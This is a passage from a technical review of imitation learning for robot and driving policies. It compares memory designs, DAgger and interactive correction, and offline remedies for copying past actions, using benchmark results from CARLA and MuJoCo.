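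*MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had already used selected frames in a different design, which has two policies. The high-level policy, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, receives recent frames and up to eight selected ones. It writes a short instruction, such as "look in left bin", and marks recent frames as candidates to remember. The low-level policy carries out the instruction using the current images and the robot's joint positions.

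Neighbouring frames are often nominated together, so the system groups nominations no more than five frames apart and keeps the median frame of each group. For example, frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10 form two groups, and the memory keeps frames 3 and 10. To train the high-level policy, a person decides once for each kind of step whether to remember its first frame, its last frame or neither. A program then labels all the demonstrations by these rules.

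The system needed 50 demonstrations for each of three real tasks, plus 10 to 15 recordings in which a person corrected common failures. Sridhar and colleagues report that it did better than earlier methods on all three. The high-level policy runs about once a second and the low-level policy about twice a second, each on its own server.

*BPP* objects that the low-level policy in this system has no memory. If a robot has to shake a bottle three times and the instruction is just "shake the bottle", the low-level policy can't count the shakes, so the high-level policy would have to issue a separate instruction for each one.

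### Compressing history into a learned summary

Asking a large model what to remember while the robot is moving is slow and can be expensive. Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, use such models only during training. Their method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about frames from each demonstration, such as whether the gripper is above the bowl. For each run of positive answers, the method keeps the middle frame as the event.
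2. A second model points to named objects in the event frames and in frames sampled at regular intervals. The small image patches at those points form the set to remember.
3. An encoder reads the whole history up to the present and compresses it into one list of numbers, called the workspace token. A decoder has to reconstruct the patches from the token.
4. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a diffusion policy on recent tokens and the robot's own state.

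The decoder has eight slots, and there may be fewer patches than slots. Training first matches slots to patches so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It then minimizes

λ₁ · (1/|Sₜ|) Σ ‖p̂ − p‖² + λ₂ · (error in predicting which slots are in use)

where Sₜ is the set of patches, p is a patch in it and p̂ is the reconstruction in the matched slot. This loss rewards the token for storing the chosen events and gives it no direct reward for storing the previous action. The encoder could still store some information about that action, and Dashora and colleagues didn't test for it.

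The robot needs the vision-language models only during training. It took 49.2 milliseconds to choose a new block of actions, compared with 41.3 for a diffusion policy with two frames and 199.5 to 302 for a version that selected frames with a vision-language model. Computation still grows with the square of the history's length, so very long tasks could become slow.

Dashora and colleagues used 272 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks and ran 100 trials per method. The workspace policy succeeded in 92% of trials at putting exactly five cubes in a bowl that hid them, 100% at remembering which drawer held a cube, and 89% at using a failed lift to find the balance point of a bar. The researchers also tested a real robot on dividing cubes evenly between two boxes, using 300 demonstrations and 20 trials. The workspace policy averaged 91.5% success over all four tasks, compared with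 66.8% for frame selection.

Success can depend heavily on what the token has to reconstruct. When Dashora and colleagues had it reconstruct a summary of the whole image instead of the patches, success in the cube task fell from 92% to zero, although the other two simulated tasks were hardly affected. Reconstructing only the positions of the points gave 63%. The researchers suggest that whole images include too much irrelevant detail, while point positions leave out details needed for grasping.

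Their comparison doesn't establish that learned summaries are better than selected frames in general. The frame-selection baseline was their own version of the *BPP* method with a smaller vision-language model. When they gave the baseline the correct frames during a test, it succeeded about 96% of the time, so much of the gap seems to come from errors in finding the frames. The workspace method finds events more reliably because it labels complete recordings and can use what happens after each event.

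They also found that frame selection can be too precise. In training, the policy did worse when the selected frame always came at exactly the right moment than when the timing varied a little, though too much variation also hurt. An engineer who selects training frames by hand should probably include some of the timing errors the detector will make.

Other designs use pretrained knowledge or extra supervision to guide what a memory keeps. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) uses information from a vision-language model about which past observations matter for a task. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) aims to make false correlations less likely by training a compact memory before fine-tuning it together with the policy.

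### The effect of more demonstrations

If poor coverage is the problem, more demonstrations should help. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by training nearly 200 diffusion policies, varying the task, network, history length and amount of data. They chose a standard number of demonstrations for each task and also tried half and double that number. The table shows results for the network that handled long histories best.

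| Task | Demonstrations (half, usual, double) | Longest history | Effect of a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 25, 50, 100 | 20 frames | No loss with any amount of data |
| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 20 frames | Loss with 50, no significant loss with 200 |
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 20 frames | Loss with 80, smaller with more data |
| Push a block away and back | 24, 48, 96 | 80 frames | Worse than a short history with 24, better from 48 |
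| Grasp a brick, move it away and back | 12, 24, 48 | 48 frames | Good results even with 12 |

The first three tasks don't need long memory, so the extra frames can't help a policy and may hurt it. The last two require the robot to remember which side the object came from.

Pushing needed more data than grasping, probably because grasping tolerates errors. The policies that learned to grasp the brick typically missed its centre by more than a centimetre and still succeeded. A similar error when pushing can turn the block away from its target.

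Agarwal and colleagues counted how often the robot returned the object to either side and how often it chose the correct one. With few pushing demonstrations, most policies with a long history couldn't complete the movement. Those that did usually chose the correct side. The main difficulty was controlling the robot with so many inputs, rather than remembering. Dashora and colleagues saw similar failures in their drawer task, where a policy with a long history often chose the correct drawer but missed the handle.

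The networks differed mainly in how they received the history. The common design, U-Net with FiLM, joins all the frames into one long input, so the network grows from about 89 million parameters with two frames to 235 million with 80. U-Net with cross-attention keeps the frames separate and learns how much to use each one. It has 151 million parameters regardless of history length. The two performed about equally with short histories. Cross-attention did better with long histories and little data, and the gap shrank as data increased. DiT often failed, and more data didn't noticeably improve it.

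With the common design, longer histories on Square with 50 demonstrations lowered the held-out loss but also lowered success. This looks like the old warning sign of copying. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting and distribution shift, and did not test whether the policies were copying.

One proposal for cases with little data is to train a single policy on many history lengths. A version of this starts with the shortest history and gradually adds longer ones during the first half of training. With half the usual data, it achieved 1.25 to 2 times the success of the best ordinary long-history policy, depending on the task. Policies trained this way matched the best short-history policy. The approach resembles history dropout, but the policy also sees many intermediate lengths.

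These comparisons have some uncertainty because Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once, though they ran 200 simulated trials per policy. They also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best score, which makes all the success rates somewhat optimistic.

Their marshmallow result differs sharply from the one in *BPP*. They report a high success rate over 20 real trials with 100 demonstrations and a plain history of 92 frames, while history cloning in *BPP* reached 25% with 250 demonstrations. The robots were different, and the policy in *BPP* received only four past frames, spaced three seconds apart. *BPP* also found that more data can make history cloning work as well as selected frames. In its mug task, history cloning at first got worse as demonstrations were added, but it caught up when the researchers used far more than the original 200, from a total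 of 900.

More data may not be enough for longer tasks. Dashora and colleagues trained simple policies to move to one of two goals after being shown only once which goal was correct. The success rate fell as the task got longer, and it seemed to level off even when the researchers added more demonstrations.

The kind of demonstration probably matters as much as the number. If experts always work at a steady pace, a policy can still estimate its progress from elapsed time, even with more recordings. Recordings that include missed grasps and second attempts would cover more of the histories that a robot produces on its own.

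## Correcting the policy by interaction

In training, the policy sees the expert's recorded past actions, but when it acts, it sees its own. If the expert knew something that the policy can't observe, this difference can mislead the policy however much data it has.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, with no information about where the prize is, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model chooses a box itself, it chooses at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

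Over many rounds, the same error makes a model repeat itself. In a second example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has to work out the best arm from the payouts.

Suppose the model starts by pulling arm 3 at random and wins nothing. The table shows how it would update its estimate if it treated that pull as the expert's.

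| Which arm is best | Chance that the expert pulls arm 3 | Chance that arm 3 then pays nothing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other four | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

The losing pull raises the estimated probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 33%, so losing has made arm 3 look better. After five losing pulls in a row, the estimate is 89%.

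The correct calculation leaves out the expert's column, because the model's own random choice says nothing about which arm is best. The probability then falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 7.7%, after one losing pull and to 0.1% after five. In general, if θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two calculations are

treating the action as the expert's: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

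treating the action as the model's own: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model chose the action without knowing θ.

Ortega and colleagues ran each calculation three times, for 20 rounds each. When the model treated its actions as the expert's, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. With the correct calculation, the model tried more arms at first and by the end of each run was mostly pulling the best one.

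The same thing can happen in CARLA, where the recorded expert may brake for a pedestrian the camera can't see. The expert's braking is then evidence that someone is there, so a policy that infers it from earlier frames is correct to keep braking on the recordings. But if the policy itself brakes by mistake, it may keep braking even though its own braking doesn't indicate a pedestrian.

A better network or more data won't remove this kind of copying, because copying is the best possible prediction on the recorded data. In the 2021 argument for keyframe weighting, by contrast, a policy copies because the proper solution is hard to fit. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is negligible when the observations contain nearly everything the expert knew.

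### Why recordings may not be enough

Training can correct the error if the history consists of the policy's own actions and the expert supplies the labels. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the policy chooses an action, and the expert then states what it would have done. The loss compares the policy's prediction with the expert's answer, but the run continues from the policy's action. The policy therefore learns what the expert would do after a history that contains no hints from the expert.

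Recordings can't show what would have followed an action the expert didn't take. If a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 1, but the policy would have pulled arm 3, the recording doesn't show what arm 3 would have paid or what the expert would have done next. A different recording that begins with arm 3 is no substitute, because the best arm was probably different in that one. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of pulls and payouts has this problem.

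Ortega and colleagues said that learning such policies from recordings alone is an open problem and requires assumptions about what is hidden. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) makes such assumptions. In one of its examples, a driver hears car horns, but the recordings contain only images. Its algorithm takes a diagram of which variables influence which, determines whether imitation is possible and, if so, finds a suitable policy for each action. An engineer still has to draw the right diagram, which is hard when the input is camera images.

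### Is interaction necessary?

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that interaction is necessary and sufficient to prevent compounding errors and the repeated actions that come with them.

The argument that interaction is sufficient applies to tasks with a hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode, such as a target speed. It assumes that:

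- the history eventually reveals what the policy needs to know about the hidden fact;
- the available policies include one that matches the expert in the long run;
- the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes at a limited cost.

Under these assumptions, the average reward of a policy trained by interaction approaches the expert's as the episode gets longer. Swamy and colleagues derive these limits on the long-run gap in reward per step:

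with an expert who labels the policy's runs: gap ≤ H · ε

with recordings alone: gap ≤ the sum of the errors at all steps

Here ε is the policy's remaining error late in an episode, measured on its own runs, and H is the greatest cost of recovering from one mistake. The second limit includes early errors, which are hard to avoid because the policy doesn't yet know the hidden fact. The guarantee for interaction leaves them out because they hardly affect a long-run average. That is reasonable for a gambling machine but less so for a car, which may have to recognize a hazard in its first few seconds on the road.

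The argument that interaction is necessary is weaker. The proof uses a single example, in which a policy walks along a cliff and steps off at time t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error shrinks towards zero, but the chance that it hasn't fallen after time t is ½ × ⅔ × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), which also shrinks towards zero, so the policy will almost certainly fall and earn nothing afterwards.

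This example contains no hidden information and no copying. The expert couldn't climb back up either, so H is as large as the whole episode, and the guarantee for interaction is weak too. The proof shows that a small error on recordings doesn't guarantee success on every problem, but a particular offline remedy could still work on a particular task.

Swamy and colleagues' own experiments also include cases where learning from recordings works. They used a five-armed bandit and varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. The learner that used the correct calculation matched the expert after 2,000 steps wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that treated its own actions as the expert's also succeeded at some settings, but a small change in either error rate could make it fail. It succeeded at more settings when the expert made more mistakes,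 because an unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best arm.

They say it is hard to give strong guarantees for the offline remedies by Wen, Chuang and their colleagues, or to argue that the simulation results would carry over to the real world. That objection is fair, but the remedies still produced measured gains in CARLA and on the simulated robots.

Seo and colleagues reply that interaction is often infeasible because of safety, cost and ethics. They also limit their method to tasks where the observation history contains all the information about the true state that the expert uses. In such tasks, the expert's previous action gives no further information to a policy that interprets the history perfectly. Copying then results from limited data or imperfect training, which an offline remedy can address.

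Whether that assumption holds depends partly on how engineers collect the recordings. A demonstrator who sees only the robot's camera images can't act on anything the cameras miss, whereas a person standing beside the robot or a program with access to the simulator's full state can.

### Three levels of difficulty

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems by what is needed to solve them. This depends on whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert ever visits the situations the policy will reach.

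| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Does the expert visit the policy's situations? | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not essential | Enough recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert who can answer queries |

They measure the second condition by C, the largest ratio between how often the policy and the expert visit the same situation. In the Goldilocks regime, C is finite. If the policy's error rate on recordings is ε and an episode lasts T steps, the extra cost of ordinary cloning is at most

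min(T · C · u · ε, T² · ε)

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost is the number of times the policy disagrees with the expert, u is 1.

In a hypothetical drive of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the policy would make one mistake on average if errors did not compound. With C = 5, the limit is five mistakes. In the hard regime, only the T² limit applies, and it allows 1,000 mistakes, one at every step.

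By this reasoning, offline remedies are most promising in the easy regime, where a good solution exists and they can help training find it. In the Goldilocks regime, they can lower the error rate or move the remaining errors to less harmful moments, but the multiplier C can still be large. They may also help in the hard regime, but they aren't guaranteed to.

Copying tends to make C large. An expert almost never waits at a green light with a clear road ahead, while a copying policy may spend minutes there. The policy can learn from such moments if the recordings contain a few, but if they contain none, the problem is in the hard regime. Engineers usually can't calculate C, so they can't be sure which regime their problem is in.

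Spencer and colleagues argue that the 2019 tests by de Haan and colleagues did not involve causal confusion in the strict sense, because the policies could observe all the relevant variables. They attribute the failures to limited data and unsuitable models, and report reasonable results after repeating such experiments with stronger training. They agree that hidden variables would cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

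They also found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert on several standard robot tasks. It scored 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 on Hopper, and 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on Walker2D. These tasks are fully observed, so the results are consistent with the failures on robots with hidden velocities. Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding too much can make a task unsolvable even for DAgger, and this may be why DAgger stayed far below the expert on Humanoid.

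### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
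4. Add the situations and the expert's answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps to keep a poor policy from spending time in situations a better one would never reach. The expert's share then shrinks from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert act only in the first round often works best.

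The traffic light example shows why this discourages copying. In the original 100-frame recording, the copying rule was wrong once in 99 predictions. If a copying policy then drives the same scene and stays stopped after the light turns green at frame 61, the expert labels the last 40 frames "throttle", while the copying rule predicts "brake" for all of them. Over both runs, the rule is wrong 41 times in 198, so its mean squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.207. The responsive policy's error was 0.0225, so training now favors it by a wide margin.

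Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task length T, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about u · T · ε, where ε is the lowest average error any available policy could achieve over all the situations collected. The extra cost therefore grows with T rather than T². But if the expert can't recover from the policy's mistakes, u can be as large as T, and this advantage disappears.

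DAgger and Ortega and colleagues' method both ask the expert to label the policy's own runs, but for different reasons. DAgger addresses distribution shift, which matters less as the policy gets better at predicting the expert. Ortega and colleagues' method addresses the case where the expert has hidden information, and there the policy needs labels on its own runs however good the network is. DAgger also keeps the expert's original runs in its data, where past actions reveal what the expert knew, and a few corrections may not outweigh those runs.

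### A mixed record

On robots that receive only joint positions, DAgger did well in the 2020 tests by Wen and colleagues. The table gives average rewards.

| Robot | History cloning | DAgger, 100 queries | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Reacher | −64 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
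| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The number of queries mattered most on Walker2D. With 100 queries, DAgger closed only 6% of the gap between history cloning and the expert, less than the adversary closed without any queries. With 1,000 queries, DAgger closed 86%.

The gains were smaller when the policy learned from images. In 2021, Wen and colleagues found that 1,000 DAgger queries raised the reward on Walker2D from 614 to 699, compared with 769 for softmax keyframe weighting. On Hopper, DAgger scored 1,034 with 1,000 queries, slightly more than keyframe weighting. On HalfCheetah, it scored 936 with 100 queries and 822 with 1,000, a difference well within the variation between runs.

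The results in dense NoCrash traffic were weaker still, even though DAgger used 120,000 queries.

| Speed input and method | Drives completed | Collisions in 100 drives | Average speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given, history cloning | 33.0% | 52 | 11.8 |
| Given, DAgger | 35.2% | 60 | 18.5 |
| Given, keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 43 | 14.9 |
| Withheld, history cloning | 25.7% | 61 | 15.5 |
| Withheld, DAgger | 28.3% | 63 | 17.0 |
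| Withheld, keyframe weighting | 36.8% | 45 | 14.4 |

DAgger's gain over history cloning is about two to three percentage points in both settings, which could be due to chance. When the policy was given the car's speed, DAgger's cars drove much faster but crashed more often. The policy may have learned from the corrections to get moving but not when to brake, though Wen and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

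There may also have been too few corrections. At ten frames a second, 120,000 labels cover a little over three hours of driving, so the original recordings may still have dominated the training. The result is evidence only against this amount of DAgger in this setup.

Swamy and colleagues tested more directly whether interaction helps a policy use its history. A simulated HalfCheetah had to run at a hidden target speed and received only a signal showing whether it was above or below that speed. A simulated Ant received its target speed after 200 steps. Adding five steps of history lowered the average reward of behavioural cloning on both robots, but caused no sharp drop with DAgger. By the end of an episode, DAgger with history also predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it.

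Both methods used the same amount of computation, but DAgger had more labelled data. Cloning used 25 demonstrations, while on HalfCheetah DAgger added nine rounds of 20 labelled runs. Some of DAgger's advantage may come from the extra data. Giving cloning another 180 expert demonstrations would have tested this.

### What corrections cost

In CARLA, the expert is a program, so querying it takes little computation. Queries are much harder for human experts, who have to say quickly and exactly how far they would turn the wheel at each moment, without feeling the car respond. Spencer and colleagues regard this as impractical in many settings.

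DAgger also requires running the policy before it is safe. On a road, a policy that fails to brake could hit someone before the expert has labelled anything. A safety driver can take over, but the data will then contain fewer of the situations that follow a serious mistake.

If a person steps in only when the robot fails, fewer labels are needed. Sridhar and colleagues needed only a few such corrections for each task. This is practical for a slow robot arm, though the person still has to notice the failure in time.

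### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Disturbing the expert during demonstrations can provide some of the benefit of DAgger without running the policy. Engineers briefly push the car off course and record how the expert recovers. The recordings then include more of the situations that an imperfect policy will reach, which should lower C.

CARLA100 already includes this remedy, adding noise to 10% of the expert's actions. It also uses two side cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, to imitate views from a car that has drifted. Every NoCrash policy trained on this dataset therefore learned from both the noise and the side views, but history cloning still copied its previous action.

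Short disturbances probably teach a policy more about returning to its lane than about moving off after a mistaken stop. When a disturbance makes the car swerve briefly, the expert soon steers back. To show recovery from copying, the noise would have to hold the car at a green light for several seconds before the expert set off. This would be easy in a simulator, but on a real road it would obstruct traffic. Random steering could also cause a crash there, so engineers would have to keep the disturbances small or use a closed track.

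### Practising in a simulator

Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that needs a simulator and stored demonstrations but no further help from the expert. In one version, the policy drives in the simulator, and the method estimates how often the policy reaches each recorded situation relative to the expert. It weights the recordings by that ratio, retrains the policy and repeats. This gives more weight to situations the policy tends to reach, whereas keyframe weighting favors frames where copying fails.

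Reweighting with accurate ratios removes the multiplier C from the limit on extra cost, but it can't create expert labels for situations missing from the demonstrations. Estimated ratios can also become extremely large, so Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking them towards equal weights. They reported no gains in practice, because plain cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that there was little room for improvement.

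Another approach, reward matching, compares whole runs instead of individual actions. A second network is trained to find a measurement that differs between the policy's runs and the expert's, and the policy learns to remove the difference. For example, if a copying policy waits at green lights, the second network could detect that it spends more time stationary on a clear road than the expert does. In the theory by Swamy and colleagues, this approach has a long-run guarantee similar to DAgger's, but they didn't include it in their robot experiments. The simulator also has to reproduce whatever is hidden from the policy, such as the pedestrian behind the van.

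Engineers can write the reward for reinforcement learning themselves. They can start training from a cloned policy so that it doesn't have to learn basic driving by trial and error. Rewarding progress means the policy gets less reward when it waits at a green light, and a penalty for collisions discourages it from simply driving faster.

The strongest recent driving result of this kind comes from *DriveMLP*, whose planner scored far higher on nuPlan after practice in a simulator than the same network did after cloning. Practice also teaches a planner to recover from other errors, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from less copying. Measuring how much the planner relies on its own speed and steering inputs before and after practice would help separate the two effects.

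Practice in a simulator is safe for the public, but what the planner learns there may not work on real roads. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for the planner's car, the planner may learn to pull out in front of traffic that won't stop.

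## Comparing the reported gains and choosing a remedy

Most of the gains reported for these remedies can't be compared directly, because they were measured with different recordings, networks and baselines. Four papers each compare several methods trained on the same recordings and tested on the same tasks, so they are the best basis for a choice. They are Wen and colleagues' 2021 paper on keyframes, Chuang and colleagues' 2022 paper on residual action prediction, Wen and colleagues' 2022 paper on priming, and Seo and colleagues' 2023 paper on the kernel penalty.

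### Results on the same tasks

In the table, the NoCrash columns give the number of drives completed out of 100 in dense traffic, with the speed withheld. The HalfCheetah column gives rewards on a version of the task with noisy joint velocities. The carla-lane and Walker2D scores are on a scale where the expert gets about 100. The Walker2D policies received two frames of joint positions.

| Method | NoCrash, 2021 | NoCrash, 2022 | HalfCheetah, 2022 | carla-lane, 2023 | Walker2D, 2023 |
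|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame cloning | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 13.1 ± 1.8 | 489 ± 77 | – | – |
| History cloning | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 34.1 ± 7.5 | 639 ± 121 | 52.5 ± 6.2 | 53.0 ± 2.7 |
| History dropout | 25.3 ± 5.4 | 35.6 ± 3.5 | 1,215 ± 70 | – | – |
| Adversary | 27.4 ± 4.1 | 31.2 ± 5.2 | 1,148 ± 81 | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 63.1 ± 2.7 |
| Keyframe weighting | 36.8 ± 5.8 | 41.9 ± 6.2 | 1,062 ± 127 | 66.6 ± 2.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
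| Residual action prediction | – | 52.0 ± 2.3 | – | 25.3 ± 5.4 | 15.8 ± 2.0 |
| Priming | – | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 1,448 ± 74 | 58.2 ± 2.2 | 48.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kernel penalty | – | – | – | 72.9 ± 2.6 | 79.8 ± 2.3 |
| DAgger | 28.3 ± 3.5 | 42.7 ± 5.7 | 1,842 ± 10 | – | – |
| Training runs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Meaning of ± | standard deviation | standard deviation | standard deviation | standard error | standard error |

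The standard deviation over five runs is the standard error times √5 (about 2.2), so the standard error of ±6.2 for history cloning on carla-lane corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points between runs.

The 2022 NoCrash column combines results from two papers with identical baseline numbers, so the baselines almost certainly come from one set of runs. If history cloning happened to do badly in those runs, the reported gains of residual action prediction and priming are both too large. Chuang and colleagues also seem to have reused robot baselines from 2021. Their image-based Walker2D results for history cloning, dropout and the adversary exactly match those in the 2021 paper, although they report five training runs and that paper reports three.

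In nearly all the main tests of these four papers, the authors' own method had the highest average of any method that learns from recordings alone. The exception is Hopper from images, where Chuang and colleagues claim only a result comparable to keyframe weighting's. Researchers know their own method best and usually tune it most carefully, so comparisons between the other methods are more neutral. In the carla-lane results, for example, keyframe weighting was the best of the four earlier methods.

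In both research groups' work, keyframe weighting scored higher than the adversary in every test on camera images that included both methods. Chuang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can't handle inputs this large and complex. When the policy received joint readings instead, the adversary did better in 10 of 14 comparisons.

### Disagreements over NoCrash

History cloning completed 25.7 drives in 2021 and 34.1 in 2022. If the ± figures describe the spread between the three trained policies, the gap is about 1.9 times its standard error. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

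Chance is a less convincing explanation for the differences between the two columns as a whole. It would probably have lowered some scores, but all six methods that appear in both columns scored higher in 2022, by between 3.8 drives for the adversary and 14.4 for DAgger.

The researchers changed several things between 2021 and 2022. The 2021 policies output throttle and brake separately, while the 2022 policies output a single number, positive for throttle and negative for braking. In 2022, Wen and colleagues found that the single number worked better for every method except the adversary. They also doubled the initial learning rate and increased the batch size from 120 examples to 160. DAgger received 150,000 expert labels instead of 120,000. The researchers don't report testing these changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

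The new output may also explain why the adversary went from 1.8 drives above history cloning to 2.9 below it, since history cloning gained from the change and the adversary did not. But both gaps are smaller than the adversary's standard deviation, so neither paper shows that the adversary helps or hurts in this test.

Keyframe weighting beat history cloning in both years, by 11.1 drives in the first and 7.8 in the second. The second gain is less certain because the baseline runs varied widely. That gain also nearly disappeared on unfamiliar streets. In dense traffic in the new town, keyframe weighting completed 16.3 drives, history cloning 15.3, and residual action prediction 25.7.

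### An outside test of the earlier methods

The earlier remedies did much worse when Seo and colleagues tested them on carla-lane and on four robots, using two history lengths for each robot. Residual action prediction scored below history cloning in all nine tests. Keyframe weighting and priming each did so in seven, and the adversary did in four.

Averaged over the nine tests, the kernel penalty scored 69.6, the adversary 58.6, history cloning 56.9, keyframe weighting 55.0, priming 53.1 and residual action prediction 37.2. In four of its seven losses, keyframe weighting was at most 3 points behind, a gap well within the variation between runs.

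On Walker2D with two frames, residual action prediction scored 15.8 against 53.0 for history cloning, a gap too large to be chance. Seo and colleagues attribute the poor result to the lack of any penalty on dependence between the policy's action and the expert's previous action. Their own measurements leave that explanation in doubt, because on Walker2D residual action prediction had less leakage than any other method they measured according to their neural estimator, but more according to their kernel statistic.

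Differences in setup are another possible cause. On carla-lane, Seo and colleagues used 1,000 examples and a frozen image network, so neither pathway could learn to extract new visual cues. Chuang and colleagues trained their image networks on 100 hours of driving and also trained them to estimate the car's speed. The speed task can't be the whole explanation, because their method also improved results on robots without it.

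The findings on keyframe weighting conflict even for similar robot tasks. With joint positions and two frames, weighting raised the reward on Walker2D from 592 to 1,460 in a 2021 test, but lowered the score from 53.0 to 50.0 in a 2023 test. The baseline, history cloning, earned about a quarter of the expert's reward in the first test and about half of the expert's score in the second, so there may have been less copying to remove in the second.

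Tuning may also have affected the results. In five of the eight robot settings, the best weighting strength was the smallest value Seo and colleagues tried, so a smaller value might have done better. They also twice describe keyframes as moments when the action is highly predictable from past actions, which is the reverse of the 2021 definition. The error is probably only in the wording, since weighting gained 14 points on carla-lane, but anyone repeating the comparison should check the code.

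### How far the evidence reaches

Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote all four method papers from 2020 to 2022, so agreement between those papers is useful evidence that the results are repeatable, but it isn't independent replication. The outside test by Seo and colleagues supports keyframe weighting and priming on one driving task, and it supports the adversary mainly on Walker2D. It gives no support to residual action prediction, the best method in the 2022 NoCrash tests.

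The papers that introduced the adversary, keyframe weighting, residual action prediction, priming and the kernel penalty contain no tests on a real car or robot. Related ideas, such as giving more weight to moments of sustained effort or selecting a few history frames, have produced gains on real robots. Those gains don't show that a method tuned to stop copying in CARLA will work on a vehicle with delayed controls, dirty cameras and human demonstrators.

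The driving results also start from a fairly weak baseline. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that other systems already did better in CARLA. They expected their technique to help more complicated systems too, but didn't test it on one. Even with the remedy, their policy failed 48 of 100 drives in dense traffic, and about 74 of 100 in a new town.

The benchmark may also understate the value of history. In 2021, Wen and colleagues called for tests with more congestion and less predictable vehicles and pedestrians. In such tests, a remedy that keeps the history might compare more favorably with single-frame cloning.

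### An order for trying remedies

The evidence is too mixed to name a best method, so an engineer should start with changes that are easy to make and undo. The table gives a reasonable order for trying the remedies.

| Step | When to try it | Cost | What to tune | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for copying | The policy receives a history or its own speed | Training a single-frame and a history policy | Nothing | The tests separate copying from missing information and averaging |
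| Single frame with measured speed | The current readings contain nearly everything the expert used | A reliable sensor | At most, the weight of a speed-estimation task | It matches or beats history cloning in a closed-loop test, with few stalls |
| Keyframe weighting | The task needs history, and the expert rarely changes action | Minutes of preprocessing, nothing at run time | A cut-off and a weight, or one temperature | More completed runs and lower error at keyframes, with ordinary control intact |
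| Penalty on the features | The inputs are joint readings or fixed image features | More computation in training only | Its strength, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 for the kernel penalty | A higher score, and a new probe that finds less of the previous action |
| Separate pathways | The inputs are images, and the current frame usually shows what to do | A second network, also at run time | Few settings, but several choices of design | Fewer stalls without more collisions |
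| Interaction | An expert can label the policy's runs safely, or a realistic simulator exists | Expert time, simulation or supervised trials | The number of queries, or the reward | Less disagreement with the expert on the policy's own runs, and a higher score |

For image inputs, it makes sense to try weighting before changing the network, because weighting doesn't change the finished policy's design. It also did better than the other three earlier methods on carla-lane. For joint readings, an engineer could reasonably try the kernel penalty first because it has the stronger reported results, though only in tests by the researchers who proposed it.

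The four papers offer little evidence for applying several remedies at once. Chuang and colleagues combined weighting with two networks that both received the full history. This version completed 38.7 drives, compared with 41.9 for weighting in a single network. They didn't combine weighting with a pathway limited to the current frame.

Interaction should usually be tried last because it takes more effort and carries risk, but it should be tried earlier if the expert knows things that the policy can't observe. DAgger is also worth trying early when the expert is a program in a simulator, because labels then take little effort to collect.

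Tuning can produce an apparent gain where none exists. In 2021, Wen and colleagues searched six combinations of two cut-offs and three weights for their step function. Suppose all six are equally good, scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and an engineer trains three policies for each combination. The combination with the best average will then look about 4.4 points better than it is. The engineer can avoid this error by choosing the setting on one group of routes, then training new policies with it and testing them on different routes.

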